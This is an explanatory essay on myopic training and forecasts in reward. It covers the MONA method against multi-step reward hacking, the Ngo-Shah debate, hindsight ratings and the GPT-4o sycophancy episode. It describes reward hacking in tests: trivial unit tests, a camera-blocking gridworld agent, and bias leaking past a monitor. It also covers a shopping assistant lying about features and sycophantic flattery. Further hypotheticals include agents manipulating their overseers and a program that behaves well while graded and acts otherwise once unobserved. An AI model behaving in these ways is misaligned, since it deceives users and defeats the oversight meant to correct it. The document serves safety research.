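The agent that stayed at the top of the ladder in *Montezuma's Revenge* was collecting reward for a success that hadn't happened yet, because its learned reward function contained a bad forecast. Designers can also put a forecast into a reward on purpose. If the forecast is good enough, a program that considers only its next reward will choose as well as one that plans over the whole future. The firm's program could then correctly refuse to sell the patent, because its reward for the sale would already subtract the future profit lost by selling.

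### A one-step learner with a perfect forecast

Myopic optimization trains each action only on its immediate reward and gives it no credit for later ones, so the return horizon is a single step. Suppose that the designers nevertheless care about a discounted return with some discount factor $\gamma$ well above 0. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest such return that any policy can achieve from state $s$, and let $s'$ be the state that an action leads to. To each reward $r(s,a)$ the designers add $\gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$, which is the discounted value of the new state minus the value of the old one. On average the action then earns

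$$\mathbb{E}[\,r(s,a) + \gamma V^*(s')\,] - V^*(s) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) = A^*(s,a).$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards. Since $V^*(s)$ is the largest $Q^*$ in that state, the advantage $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$ is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. If the reward is $A^*$, a program that picks the action with the highest immediate reward therefore makes the best long-run choice in every state.

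The corridor of five rooms is a numerical example. As before, leaving the fifth room gives a reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, but now the program can also take a prize of 0.5 in the first room and quit. A one-step learner on the plain rewards takes the prize, because walking to the second room gives no reward. With the added term, the learner walks, because walking gives $0 + 0.9 \times 0.73 - 0.66$, which rounds to 0, while the prize gives $0.5 + 0 - 0.66 = -0.16$.

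The subtracted $V^*(s)$ makes no difference to a one-step learner, since it is the same for every action in a given state. It matters when a learner adds up several rewards, because each intermediate forecast then enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For any forecast $\Phi$, right or wrong, the total over $h$ steps is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k\big[R_{k+1} + \gamma\Phi(S_{k+1}) - \Phi(S_k)\big] = \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k R_{k+1} + \gamma^h\Phi(S_h) - \Phi(S_0).$$

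The program can't change $\Phi(S_0)$, so the only forecast that affects its choice is the one for the state it reaches at the end of its horizon, weighted by $\gamma^h$. That weight shrinks toward zero as the horizon grows, leaving the choice to depend on actual rewards, whereas over one step it depends almost entirely on the forecast. If someone had wrongly set the second room's value at 0.5, the one-step learner would value walking at 0.45 and take the prize. A learner that adds up all five rewards would still walk, whatever the forecast for the second room.

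Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced this kind of addition, called potential-based shaping. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021) later combined short-sighted optimization with a heuristic guide to improve exploration and learning.

Suppose a buyer offers the firm five million for the patent, and the best forecast puts the loss of later profit at eight million in present value. Selling then scores three million below refusing. An evaluator that predicts this reward perfectly has a horizon of one step, yet it ranks plans by their effects on the firm over decades. In the regression, an exact figure for the quarter removed the weight on ten-year prospects. Here the target includes the long run, so better data would only make the evaluator track the forecast more closely.

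### MONA

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method from Google DeepMind that uses the same principle, though more for safety than for far-sightedness. The method is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward in a way that its designers wouldn't want if they understood it. It mainly targets hacks that take several steps, none of which would have earned the reward alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning can find such plans even if no human could understand them, because a large reward at the end reinforces every step that led there.

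The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The agent chooses

$$\pi(s) = \operatorname*{argmax}_a\,\big[\,r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\,\big],$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward from the environment and $r^A$ is an approval reward. An overseer (a person, or a model that stands in for one) gives the approval when the agent acts, according to how useful the action looks for what comes later. If the overseer's estimate equals the best achievable value of the next state, this is the derivation above without the subtracted term, and Farquhar and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is optimal. If the estimate is instead the value of letting some expert take over, they prove that the agent does at least as well as the expert in every state. An imitator that copied the expert perfectly could only match it.

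The MONA paper's main theorem is about control incentives, a concept from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues. An agent has a control incentive on a quantity if it could get more reward by controlling that quantity directly. In a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to whatever it influences, the incentive exists when a chain of arrows runs from the action, through the quantity, to a reward that the agent is optimizing. Every later state and reward lies on such a chain for an ordinary agent, but for a MONA agent, only the state that the action directly produces and the two parts of the immediate reward do. A MONA agent's action still affects later states, but no arrow leads from those states to a reward that the agent is optimizing.

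The theorem is consistent with the patent example because a MONA agent's reward depends on the overseer's forecast, not on what later happens to the firm. If the forecast turns out to be wrong, the reward does not change. The agent can therefore refuse the sale because of what the firm would become in ten years without having a control incentive on the firm's state in ten years. It still has an incentive to influence the forecast, for instance by making a rater believe that an action will turn out well.

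The theorem also doesn't rule out accidental hacks. The first step of a long hack might earn high approval for some unrelated reason, and a one-step learner would then take it. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a longer horizon doesn't always bring higher reward. They construct a three-step task in which an agent that looks one step ahead ends with a total of 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead ends with −91. They think accidental hacks are much less dangerous than ones an agent has been optimized to find, because long plans that merely appear to succeed are hard to find by chance.

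### Three tests and a sweep

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the two that used a language model, both methods used the same rewards for each step, and the only difference was that ordinary training also credited the first step with the second step's reward.

The first environment imitates a developer who has to rely on an AI system to help define success. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024, reads a programming problem and writes ten test cases. A fixed copy of the model grades the tests for validity and correctness, though not for how much of the problem they cover. The agent then writes code and earns reward for passing its own tests. Over ten training runs per method, ordinary training taught the agent to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. Its measured reward was higher than MONA's,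 and its code did worse on good tests that the researchers had held back. (They had prompted the model to behave like a bad programmer, so that training would have something to improve, and they suspect that this affected learning in subtle ways.)

It isn't obvious why the model trained with MONA avoided the trivial tests. A trivial test can be correct, so a one-step learner graded only on correctness has no incentive to write a demanding one. When the podcast host Daniel Filan raised this with David Lindner, one of the researchers, Lindner's best guess was that the grader scored thorough tests slightly higher, although its instructions covered only correctness. He said they hadn't tried a grader without this bias. MONA removed the extra reward for writing easy tests, but avoiding them probably also required either slightly higher scores for thorough tests or a model that already tended to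 write them.

In the loan environment, the same model rewrites a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then makes a decision from the rewritten text. In the data, the right decision always agrees with nationality. Across five training runs per method, ordinary training made decisions depend on nationality, despite a monitor meant to prevent this, while MONA did not.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step, and the episode ends when the camera sees a box go in. The researchers want one box in the hole, but the agent can earn more by first blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both in. The researchers computed the agent's policy without a language model, using value iteration, which computes a value for every state of the grid.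 They took the approval from the value function of a policy that does the task as intended.

The researchers varied both the agent's horizon and the quality of the forecast in this simple setting. With an accurate forecast, an agent that looked one step ahead pushed in one box, and agents with long enough horizons blocked the camera. When the researchers added noise to the forecast, the agents with the shortest horizons began to fail at the task, and good performance required a longer horizon. This is roughly what we would expect from the $h$-step sum, since real rewards determine more of the comparison when the horizon is longer. Even with large noise, there was at least one horizon at which the agent did well without blocking the camera. It is hard to guess how wide that safe range would be in a realistic task, because it presumably depends on the hack taking longer to produce reward than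 the honest solution. In another run, MONA trained a policy that already blocked the camera to stop doing so, which shows that it does more than steer early exploration.

Lindner suggests making each step last as long as it can while developers remain confident that the agent couldn't do catastrophic or irreversible harm within it. For example, an agent might work for an hour before an overseer judges whether its approach is good, instead of working for a day and being graded on the final result. Lindner also notes that the usual training of chatbots on human ratings is already close to MONA, because it optimizes one response at a time.

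### When outcomes leak into the approval

The protection disappears if the approval depends on what actually happens. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in a variant of the loan task. After the agent's first step, a frozen model completed the task, and the agent received the resulting score as approval for that step. Training was still myopic, with one step of credit, but multi-step reward hacking came back because the agent now had a reason to coordinate with the frozen model instead of its own later self.

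Incentives can thus be quite different under the same one-step return horizon, depending on how the overseer determines approval. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways of doing this, ordered roughly from safest to least safe.

| What the overseer does | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and approves actions that would help | Very safe, but the agent learns only plans that the overseer could carry out |
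| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | Still quite safe, and less restrictive, because judging a plan is easier than making one |
| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | Traders may foresee a high score without mentioning that a hack produces it |
| Finishes the task in a simulator and uses the score | The agent gains by nudging the overseer into completing a hack |
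| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Close to ordinary training, except for whatever the simulator leaves out |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality | The same as ordinary training |

A realistic overseer would also be learned and imperfect. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), an independent study without peer review, began to test this. Heath trained one classifier to predict the probability of intended behaviour and another to predict the probability of hacking, and used the difference between them as the approval. In the best of these runs the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. In the MONA researchers' released data, exact approval produced 99.9% intended behaviour and no hacking, while ordinary training produced 91.5% hacking. Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million for the originals,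 and he attributes the poor result to too little training. An agent that seldom gets anything done will seldom tamper with a camera either, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

Lindner said the biggest gap in the original work was the lack of a very realistic demonstration. The researchers also knew the hack in each of the three environments in advance, whereas MONA is meant to prevent hacks that nobody has thought of.

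### The dispute over approval

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued against this kind of training in a 2020 essay, and Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, replied to him. They agreed that an agent trained myopically can still think about the long term. If approval depends on long-run consequences, an agent that can work out those consequences will earn more of it.

Ngo made this precise with an equivalence. Take any approval function $M(s,a)$ and define a reward

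$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a').$$

The best long-run values for a reward satisfy $Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[R + \gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')]$, and substituting $M$ for $Q^*$ makes the two maximum terms cancel. So $M$ gives the best long-run values for the reward $R$, and a far-sighted agent trained on $R$ would have the same best policy as a myopic agent trained on $M$. In the corridor, approval of 0.66 for walking and 0.5 for the prize converts back into the original rewards of 0 and 0.5. Ngo argued that the same planning helps both agents, and that any dangerous thinking that would help the far-sighted agent would also help the myopic one.

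The weakness of the equivalence is that it holds for every approval function. Another commenter pointed out that this includes approval scores drawn at random. An agent that follows random scores has no particular tendency to gather power, so whether approval is dangerous must depend on how the overseer computes it.

Ngo also thought the method was too demanding. To score an action before its consequences arrive, an overseer has to foresee the mechanisms the agent is supposed to exploit, and so probably has to be smarter than the agent. In Go, for example, judging how good each move was is much harder than checking who won. Ngo granted that training for decades-long plans needs some forecasting whatever the method, because nobody can wait decades to grade them.

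Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA has a drawback, and they don't recommend it for current systems. Their example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move because no overseer would have approved it. Filan, who follows computer Go, is less sure, because the professionals took the move seriously once it was played. He would like someone to train a Go program on the judgment of a good amateur and see how far it surpasses the amateur. The theorem about experts guarantees only that the program would be no worse than the amateur, assuming perfect optimization.

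On safety, Shah mainly argued that a small mistake in a reward for outcomes can make a catastrophic plan score highest, while a small mistake in approval is unlikely to. He gave the example of a well-known boat-racing game in which an agent learned to go round in circles and collect points. A person asked to approve each action wouldn't have approved of the circling. Ngo countered with a supervisor who wants berries and approves of any action that should lead to more berries. If gaining power leads to more berries, and the supervisor predicts this correctly, the agent learns to gain power. Shah replied that a supervisor who saw the agent trying to take over the world to get berries would disapprove. Ngo said that a reward function could penalize that too, provided that someone noticed it.

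Ngo also gave an example of manipulation that could work despite the one-step limit. An agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, planning a book that will sell well and contain pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to imagine the rest of the book. If the imagined version is detailed enough, its propaganda influences the supervisor, who then approves the paragraph that leads to it. A vaguer version might be harmless, but a supervisor with only vague foresight couldn't train an agent to build a rocket, because that depends on choosing the right bolts months in advance.

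Shah and Ngo couldn't agree on whether people can judge actions without estimating their consequences. Shah thought they can, and said that most people don't predict the outcome before they reject killing one patient to save five with the organs. Ngo thought people would ultimately judge novel, large-scale plans by the outcomes they expect. Shah also expected overseers, with help from other AI systems, to be stronger than the agents they train. He agreed that if the agent is stronger, myopic training probably isn't much better than ordinary training at making it generalize well.

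The experiments settle part of this disagreement. Ngo argued that a supervisor who waits to see how things turn out before giving approval makes manipulation possible again, and the loan task with a frozen decision maker supports this. The same concern applies to hindsight feedback, where raters score an action after seeing its results. In Shah's favour, approval didn't have to be very accurate in these tasks to produce useful behaviour without hacking. But the tasks had at most one or two difficult steps, and the approval came from graders or policies that already favoured the intended solution. They don't test Ngo's claim about competitive agents, which concerns tasks where the overseer can't say in advance what a good plan looks like.

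When Filan raised the novel with him, Lindner conceded that a manipulative policy could be optimal even under MONA. But he replied that training changes a model in small local steps, and that a model which isn't already planning to deceive its overseer will rarely receive approval for the first step. Filan then imagined an agent that makes chemicals, one of which makes people slightly woozy and generous with praise. An overseer who foresees their own future praise, but not the reason for it, would approve a little now, and each small step towards a stronger drug would earn more approval. Lindner accepted the example and blamed the approval, which had let a future reward affect the present one. They agreed that the risk comes from an overseer who foresees the high score but not how it will come about. An overseer who doesn't foresee the score has no reason to approve, and one who also sees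 how the agent will get it will object.

### Short-term reward for long-term profit

Carlsmith considers nearly the same arrangement in a company. The developers want a model that maximizes profit over many years, so they give it short-term rewards for actions they think will probably do that. The model might learn to pursue the short-term reward itself. But if the oversight is good enough, he writes, the policy that earns the most reward could be one that actually optimizes for long-term profit, or for some other long-term outcome. In that case, he thinks it natural to say that training directly pressures the model towards the longer-term goal.

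So if the reward contains a forecast, the claim that training puts no direct pressure on a model to care about anything after the incentivized episode needs a careful reading. Carlsmith still counts only actual consequences, which means the profit goal lies beyond the episode. The updates respond to the overseer's opinion of the action, which exists within the episode, because the profit doesn't exist yet.

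Carlsmith acknowledges that it is hard to say where an episode ends. Suppose a model acts on day 1 and its action will yield some number of gold coins on day 5. An ordinary trainer waits, counts the coins, and updates the model on day 6. A trainer who can predict the count perfectly makes the same update on day 3. If the episode lasts until day 5 in the first case, it seems to last until day 5 in the second, even though the coins haven't arrived when the model is updated. Carlsmith warns that developers who use this kind of prediction could end up with long-horizon optimizers after fairly short episodes.

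The commenter who called the concept confused objected to this use of a definition. The episode does the incentivizing, the commenter argued, but it doesn't follow that training incentivizes only caring about the episode. Developers with superb tools for reading a network's internals could reward any pattern that shows concern for events after some date. The reward would arrive early, yet they would be training for long-term concern as explicitly as anyone could. A definition under which this training doesn't directly pressure the model to care about later events is misleading at best. The commenter compared it to keeping a number $x$ small, which keeps $x^2$ small too, whichever of the two is targeted, so what matters is how reliably the thing rewarded goes together with the long-term goal.

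The objection seems right about pressure. Whether training favours a long-term goal depends on the rewards and what goes along with them, not on how we define terms. But Carlsmith's causal boundary still marks how far ahead actual outcomes can correct the training, which the commenter's account leaves out. If a program is rewarded with quarterly profit plus an overseer's approval for ten-year prospects, training can push it to care about the next decade, but only the quarter's outcomes can correct its rewards, not those of year ten. If the overseer overrates patents, training will keep rewarding too much attention to patents for as long as the overseer does.

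### Wanting profit and wanting approval

Such a program could come to want either long-run profit or approval. Its goal scope would be ten years or more if it wanted profit and a single step if it wanted approval, with the same return horizon and the same rewards in both cases. An engineer couldn't tell which it wanted by looking for thoughts about the distant future inside the program, because a program that wants approval also has to think about the next decade if its overseer does.

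The approval for an action always equals its true long-run value plus the overseer's error, so for a program that is estimating both,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{approval}\mid a] = \mathbb{E}[\text{long-run value}\mid a] + \mathbb{E}[\text{error}\mid a].$$

If the program expects the same error in the overseer's estimate of every action, the goals of profit and approval rank all actions identically. An overseer can thus be very inaccurate and still leave the goals indistinguishable, as long as the program can't tell where the mistakes are. If it can tell, the two goals can favor different actions. Suppose the program correctly estimates that a new plant is worth eight million over ten years and a rebranding campaign is worth two, while the overseer would value the plant at five and the campaign at six. A program pursuing profit builds the plant and receives a reward of 5, while one pursuing approval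 runs the campaign and receives 6.

Training rewards the approval seeker in every such case, because the reward measures approval. This works against a genuine profit goal, but how strongly depends on how often such cases occur, and they should be rare while the program knows less than its overseer. By the time it knows more, it may already have a settled goal. Lindner describes MONA as a method for fixing what training rewards, not for the separate problem of a model that behaves well in training while wanting something else. A program that wanted long-run profit and understood its situation might run the campaign, take the 6, and wait to build the plant until nobody was grading it.

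## Scoring one reply for a person's long-run welfare

The overseers of a chatbot have a harder forecast to make than the overseers of a firm. Suppose a user tells an assistant that he wants to leave his job and open a café, and asks what it thinks. The developers want replies to benefit users, so they have told raters to score each one from 1 to 10 for its likely effect on the user's life over the next six months. The return horizon is a single reply, even though the score is a prediction about those six months.

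A rater reads the conversation, imagines how the café might turn out, and gives the reply a 7. The developers need far more scores than people can supply, so they train a reward model, a network that predicts the score a rater would give. Then they train the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Six months later the café may be thriving or the user may be in debt, but nobody tells the rater, and neither network changes as a result. The firm's accountants reported its profit each quarter, but here nobody observes any part of the long-run welfare the score is supposed to measure.

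So the reward model learns the raters' opinion of a text, which, like the overseer's approval of a plan, is the true effect plus an error. Hiring more raters averages out careless mistakes but not shared ones. The regression from the firm's case shows roughly how much a shared mistake can matter. Let $x_1$ now be the reply's true effect on the user's life and $x_2$ how warmly it agrees with him. The rater also has a rough impression of how sound the advice is, $m = x_1 + e$, with $s = 1$ as before. If raters believe that warmth and benefit have a correlation of 0.8, their best estimate of the benefit puts a weight of 0.59 on warmth and 0.26 on soundness. If the true correlation is 0, the right weights are 0 and 0.5. Enough data on what happened to users would correct the weights. Without it, the reward model learns the raters' weights, and one standard deviation of extra warmth raises the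 assistant's reward more than twice as much as one standard deviation of real benefit.

The score can reasonably depend on present signs, as every forecast does. A doctor, for example, forecasts recovery from today's blood pressure. But doctors have records of which patients recovered, so they can find out if a sign they trusted was worthless.

### Raters who see the outcome first

One remedy is to let the rater see some consequences before scoring. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tried this with simulated consequences, mostly in an imaginary shop. Each case has three products from a category such as televisions, each with a price and eight features. Only the assistant sees the full list, so a customer who needs 8K resolution has to ask. The customer then buys one product or nothing. The true utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement.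 For a suitable product, it is the lowest price among the suitable products divided by the price paid, so it is at most 1.

The raters in training were simulated too. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, made the purchasing choice, and indicated which of two conversations it preferred. In the ordinary condition, it judged the conversations without seeing how the purchase worked out. In the hindsight condition, it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met the customer's requirement. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each task and used 10,000 of them to train two small assistants, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

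When the Llama-2 assistant was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell below zero. In one example, it claimed that two of the three products had 8K resolution, when none did. The version trained with hindsight told the customer that none did. Both satisfaction and true utility rose during that version's training.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people, recruited online, try the finished Llama-3 assistants in ten shopping scenarios, half of them with each version. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could keep or return the product.

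| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally before they learned the outcome. A developer with only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second assistant, even though its customers did much better. The first assistant's immediate ratings also had no significant correlation with true utility.

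The paper's explanation is that a customer's forecast depends on what the assistant has just told them, so an assistant can earn a better rating by raising false hopes. The simulated outcome comes from a model that doesn't take the assistant's claims as evidence. It can still be wrong, but the assistant can't profit by making it more wrong. (MONA's designers warn that approval based on outcomes brings back multi-step hacks, but an assistant in this shop has no way to alter a television's resolution.)

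The café case is much harder to simulate than the shop case. The simulator could judge a purchase by checking a product against a list, but to judge the reply about the café, it would have to generate six months of somebody's life from what it had learned about advice and happiness. If it treats warm encouragement as good for people, as the raters do, the simulated user will come back and thank the assistant for it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for long processes with many stages.

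### The GPT-4o update

A related problem arose in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

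OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This early assessment covered the changes together, so it doesn't show how much the ratings alone contributed.

The checks before release had the same weakness as the reward. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the model based on the users' reaction.

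The error was to treat users' approval as sufficient evidence that the update was good for them. Unlike in the café case, nobody had labelled a thumbs-up as a measure of long-run welfare. OpenAI promised to weigh "long-term user satisfaction" heavily. That would help users who later feel misled, like the shoppers who returned their televisions, but it would do less for someone who stays satisfied with the assistant while seeing less and less of their friends.

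Developers' published guidelines now cover more than user satisfaction. In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic wants its model Claude to consider how users' lives will go in the long run as well as what they want now. Claude should avoid sycophancy and encourage reliance on itself only where the person would endorse it on reflection. If someone relies on it for emotional support, it can give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimize replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. Anthropic wants the model itself to weigh the user's future, whereas OpenAI's commitment concerns what the company optimizes for.

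A rater who applies either standard to one reply can still judge it only from the conversation. OpenAI acknowledges a version of this difficulty, that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons.

### Measuring people weeks later

Several trials have measured people's welfare after the conversations ended, which gives some idea of which signs a rater could trust. Expressed empathy may be an unreliable one. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC News, 2026) describes a student trial in which a chatbot expressed more empathy than human partners did and reduced negative mood. Two weeks later, only students who had texted another student were less lonely. A rater who scored the transcripts by expressed empathy would have preferred the chatbot's.

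Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, ran a much larger trial in France. They asked one group to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The conversations increased loneliness and depressive feelings, lowered life satisfaction, and led participants to eat more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, a press article on the trial, that 12,365 people took part and that those in the AI group found the conversations pleasant. If so, ratings of each conversation would have been favourable even though the month of conversations left people worse off.

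People's immediate reactions can also make advice look worse for them than it turns out to be. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of the advice group said they had followed the advice, compared with 60% of the control group. So advice from a single chatbot conversation can affect what people do. The advice temporarily lowered well-being, but there was no lasting difference from the control group. A score based on how people felt straight afterwards would have penalised advice that had no measurable lasting effect on their well-being.

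The evidence on whether chatbots reduce loneliness is mixed. Knowledge at Wharton describes experiments in which 15 minutes with a friendly, empathetic chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and a further study that found a benefit over a week of daily conversations. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot conversation for four weeks and found that the kind of conversation had no significant effect (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have been worse off for other reasons.

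The choice of measure also matters. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. More use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected instead predicted more chatbot use later.

These trials compare habits, partners or kinds of conversation. None tests whether a reward model's score for a particular reply predicts what happens to the person who receives it.

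### What the label leaves open

A feature in a reward model may be labeled "long-run welfare" because developers trained it on scores that raters gave under that heading, or because an engineer noticed that it responds to text about savings, recovery and friendships. Neither reason shows that the feature would respond if a user's prospects got worse while the tone of the reply stayed the same. (Theories of representation differ on whether the raters' intent is enough to make the feature about welfare.) If the score mostly depends on how much a reply agrees with the user, an assistant that picks the highest-scoring reply is selecting for agreement, and the label is poor evidence of a goal that spans months.

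A simple first test is to edit a reply and compare the scores. The man with the café could be given four answers, encouraging or cool in tone, with or without a warning to save six months' living costs before he resigns. If tone changes the score a lot and the warning hardly changes it, the evaluator may not be measuring his long-run welfare. The test can't settle this, because encouragement might help people more than the warning does.

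To test whether the score forecasts welfare or only tracks agreeableness, developers would need to know how users fare later. They could randomly assign the four replies to consenting users who ask similar questions, then record their debts, employment, time with friends and life satisfaction six months later. If the score forecasts welfare, replies with higher scores should lead to better lives, even when compared with equally agreeable replies. If it only tracks agreeableness, they should do no better in that comparison.

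Random assignment is important because a reward model can predict users' futures without predicting how a reply affects them. A user who mentions a large inheritance will probably be fine whatever the assistant tells him. In ordinary records, a score that reflected the inheritance would correlate with later welfare and seem to pass the test.

The main obstacle is that one reply usually has little effect on a person's long-run welfare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about $16/d^2$ people in each of two groups. That is 1,600 people per group for $d = 0.1$ and 40,000 for $d = 0.02$. Fréget and colleagues had about 6,200 people per group, enough to reliably detect effects of about 0.05, but their participants talked to an AI every day for four weeks, which is far more exposure than one reply. A company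 with hundreds of millions of users could run larger trials. It could also assign each person to one model for several months so that small effects add up, but this would show which model was better for people, not which features of its replies made the difference.

If developers fed six-month outcomes back into the reward instead of using them only as a test, what Carlsmith calls the incentivized episode would grow from one reply to six months. The assistant could then gain from anything that improved the recorded outcomes, including influencing how users answer the survey. Keeping the outcomes out of the reward removes most of that pressure, but some remains if developers discard every model that does badly on the follow-up and release the one that does best.

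## Where the evaluator sits when an AI system acts

The reward model that shaped the assistant's manner is no longer running when the assistant answers the man with the café. The firm's program, by contrast, consults its value function before every decision and picks the plan that scores highest. If an engineer doubled the value function's weight on ten-year prospects, the program might refuse a deal the next day that it would have accepted before the change. The same sort of change to the reward model would not affect the assistant until somebody trained it again.

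A long-run feature can shape a system's goals only if it affects what the system chooses. How it does so depends on whether the evaluator runs when the system acts, runs only during training, or doesn't exist as a separate part. Developers can also change when an evaluator runs. For example, if they had the assistant draft twenty replies and send the one the reward model scored highest, the reward model would be choosing what the man reads.

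### A passed pawn in a two-move search

The idea of scoring plans at the moment of decision goes back at least to Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). Shannon began with an ideal function $f(P)$, which equals +1 if White can force a win from position $P$, 0 if the position is a draw, and −1 if Black can force a win. A machine with this function could play perfectly by looking one move ahead. Such a function exists for the simple game of Nim, and engineers had already built a machine that used it. For chess, the only known method of computing it was to follow every line of play to the end. Shannon estimated about $10^{120}$ lines, so a machine that took a microsecond over each would need more than $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move.

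He therefore proposed an approximation:

$$f(P) = 200\,\Delta_{\text{king}} + 9\,\Delta_{\text{queen}} + 5\,\Delta_{\text{rook}} + 3\,(\Delta_{\text{bishop}} + \Delta_{\text{knight}}) + \Delta_{\text{pawn}} - 0.5\,\Delta_{\text{weak}} + 0.1\,\Delta_{\text{mobility}} + \dots$$

Each $\Delta$ is White's count minus Black's. The "weak" term counts three kinds of badly placed pawn, and mobility is the number of legal moves. The machine follows every line for a fixed number of moves and applies the formula to the positions it reaches. It picks the move with the best score, assuming the opponent always replies with the move that lowers the score most.

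Shannon wanted the formula to cover effects that last longer than the lines the machine can calculate. His list of candidates includes passed pawns, which no enemy pawn can block or capture on their way to the far end of the board, where they can become queens. He didn't assign them a weight, so let's use 0.8. Suppose that White can either exchange pawns, which creates a passed pawn but reduces White's mobility somewhat, or move a rook to an open file. Material stays equal throughout, and the machine looks at one move by White and one reply by Black.

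| White's move | Black's reply | Passed pawn | Mobility | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange pawns | Recaptures with a rook | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Exchange pawns | Recaptures with a knight | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Rook to open file | Moves a bishop | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rook to open file | Moves a knight | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

After Black's best replies, the exchange is worth 0.4 to White and the rook move 0.3, so the machine exchanges pawns. Without the passed-pawn term, the exchange would be worth −0.4, and the machine would move the rook. If the new passed pawn is on its fourth rank, it needs at least four more moves to become a queen. The possibility of promotion decided the move, although promotion may never happen and none of the lines the machine examined includes it.

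This machine searches two moves ahead, but its return horizon extends to the end of the game, however far off that is, because the score at the end of the search stands in for the game's result. The firm's program could likewise simulate each plan for four weeks and then apply its thirteen-week value function. Its search depth would be four weeks, but its most influential features would still concern the next ten years.

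Shannon's weights were his own rough estimates, but he suggested that a higher-level program might adjust them according to the results of games. Weights fitted in this way would predict an undiscounted return over the whole game. If a programmer instead fitted them to predict the material balance five moves later, passed pawns would probably keep some weight, because some promote within five moves and others force the opponent to give up pieces to stop them. Any weight above 0.7 would lead to the same exchange in the example. Like the firm's program, this machine would have a short return horizon and a feature that concerns later events.

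It is less clear whether the machine would value the passed pawn for its own sake. If a forced checkmate comes within the search, the 200 points for the king outweigh everything else, and the machine will give up the pawn. If the checkmate lies beyond the search, the machine may protect the pawn even when giving it up would win. So the machine treats the pawn as a means in some positions and as an end in others, depending on how far away the win is.

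### What happens past the edge of the search

The scoring function's features are the machine's only information about what lies beyond its search, so it acts as if anything they miss didn't exist. *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973) calls the resulting errors the horizon effect and attributes them to an interaction between the scoring function and the rules for stopping the search.

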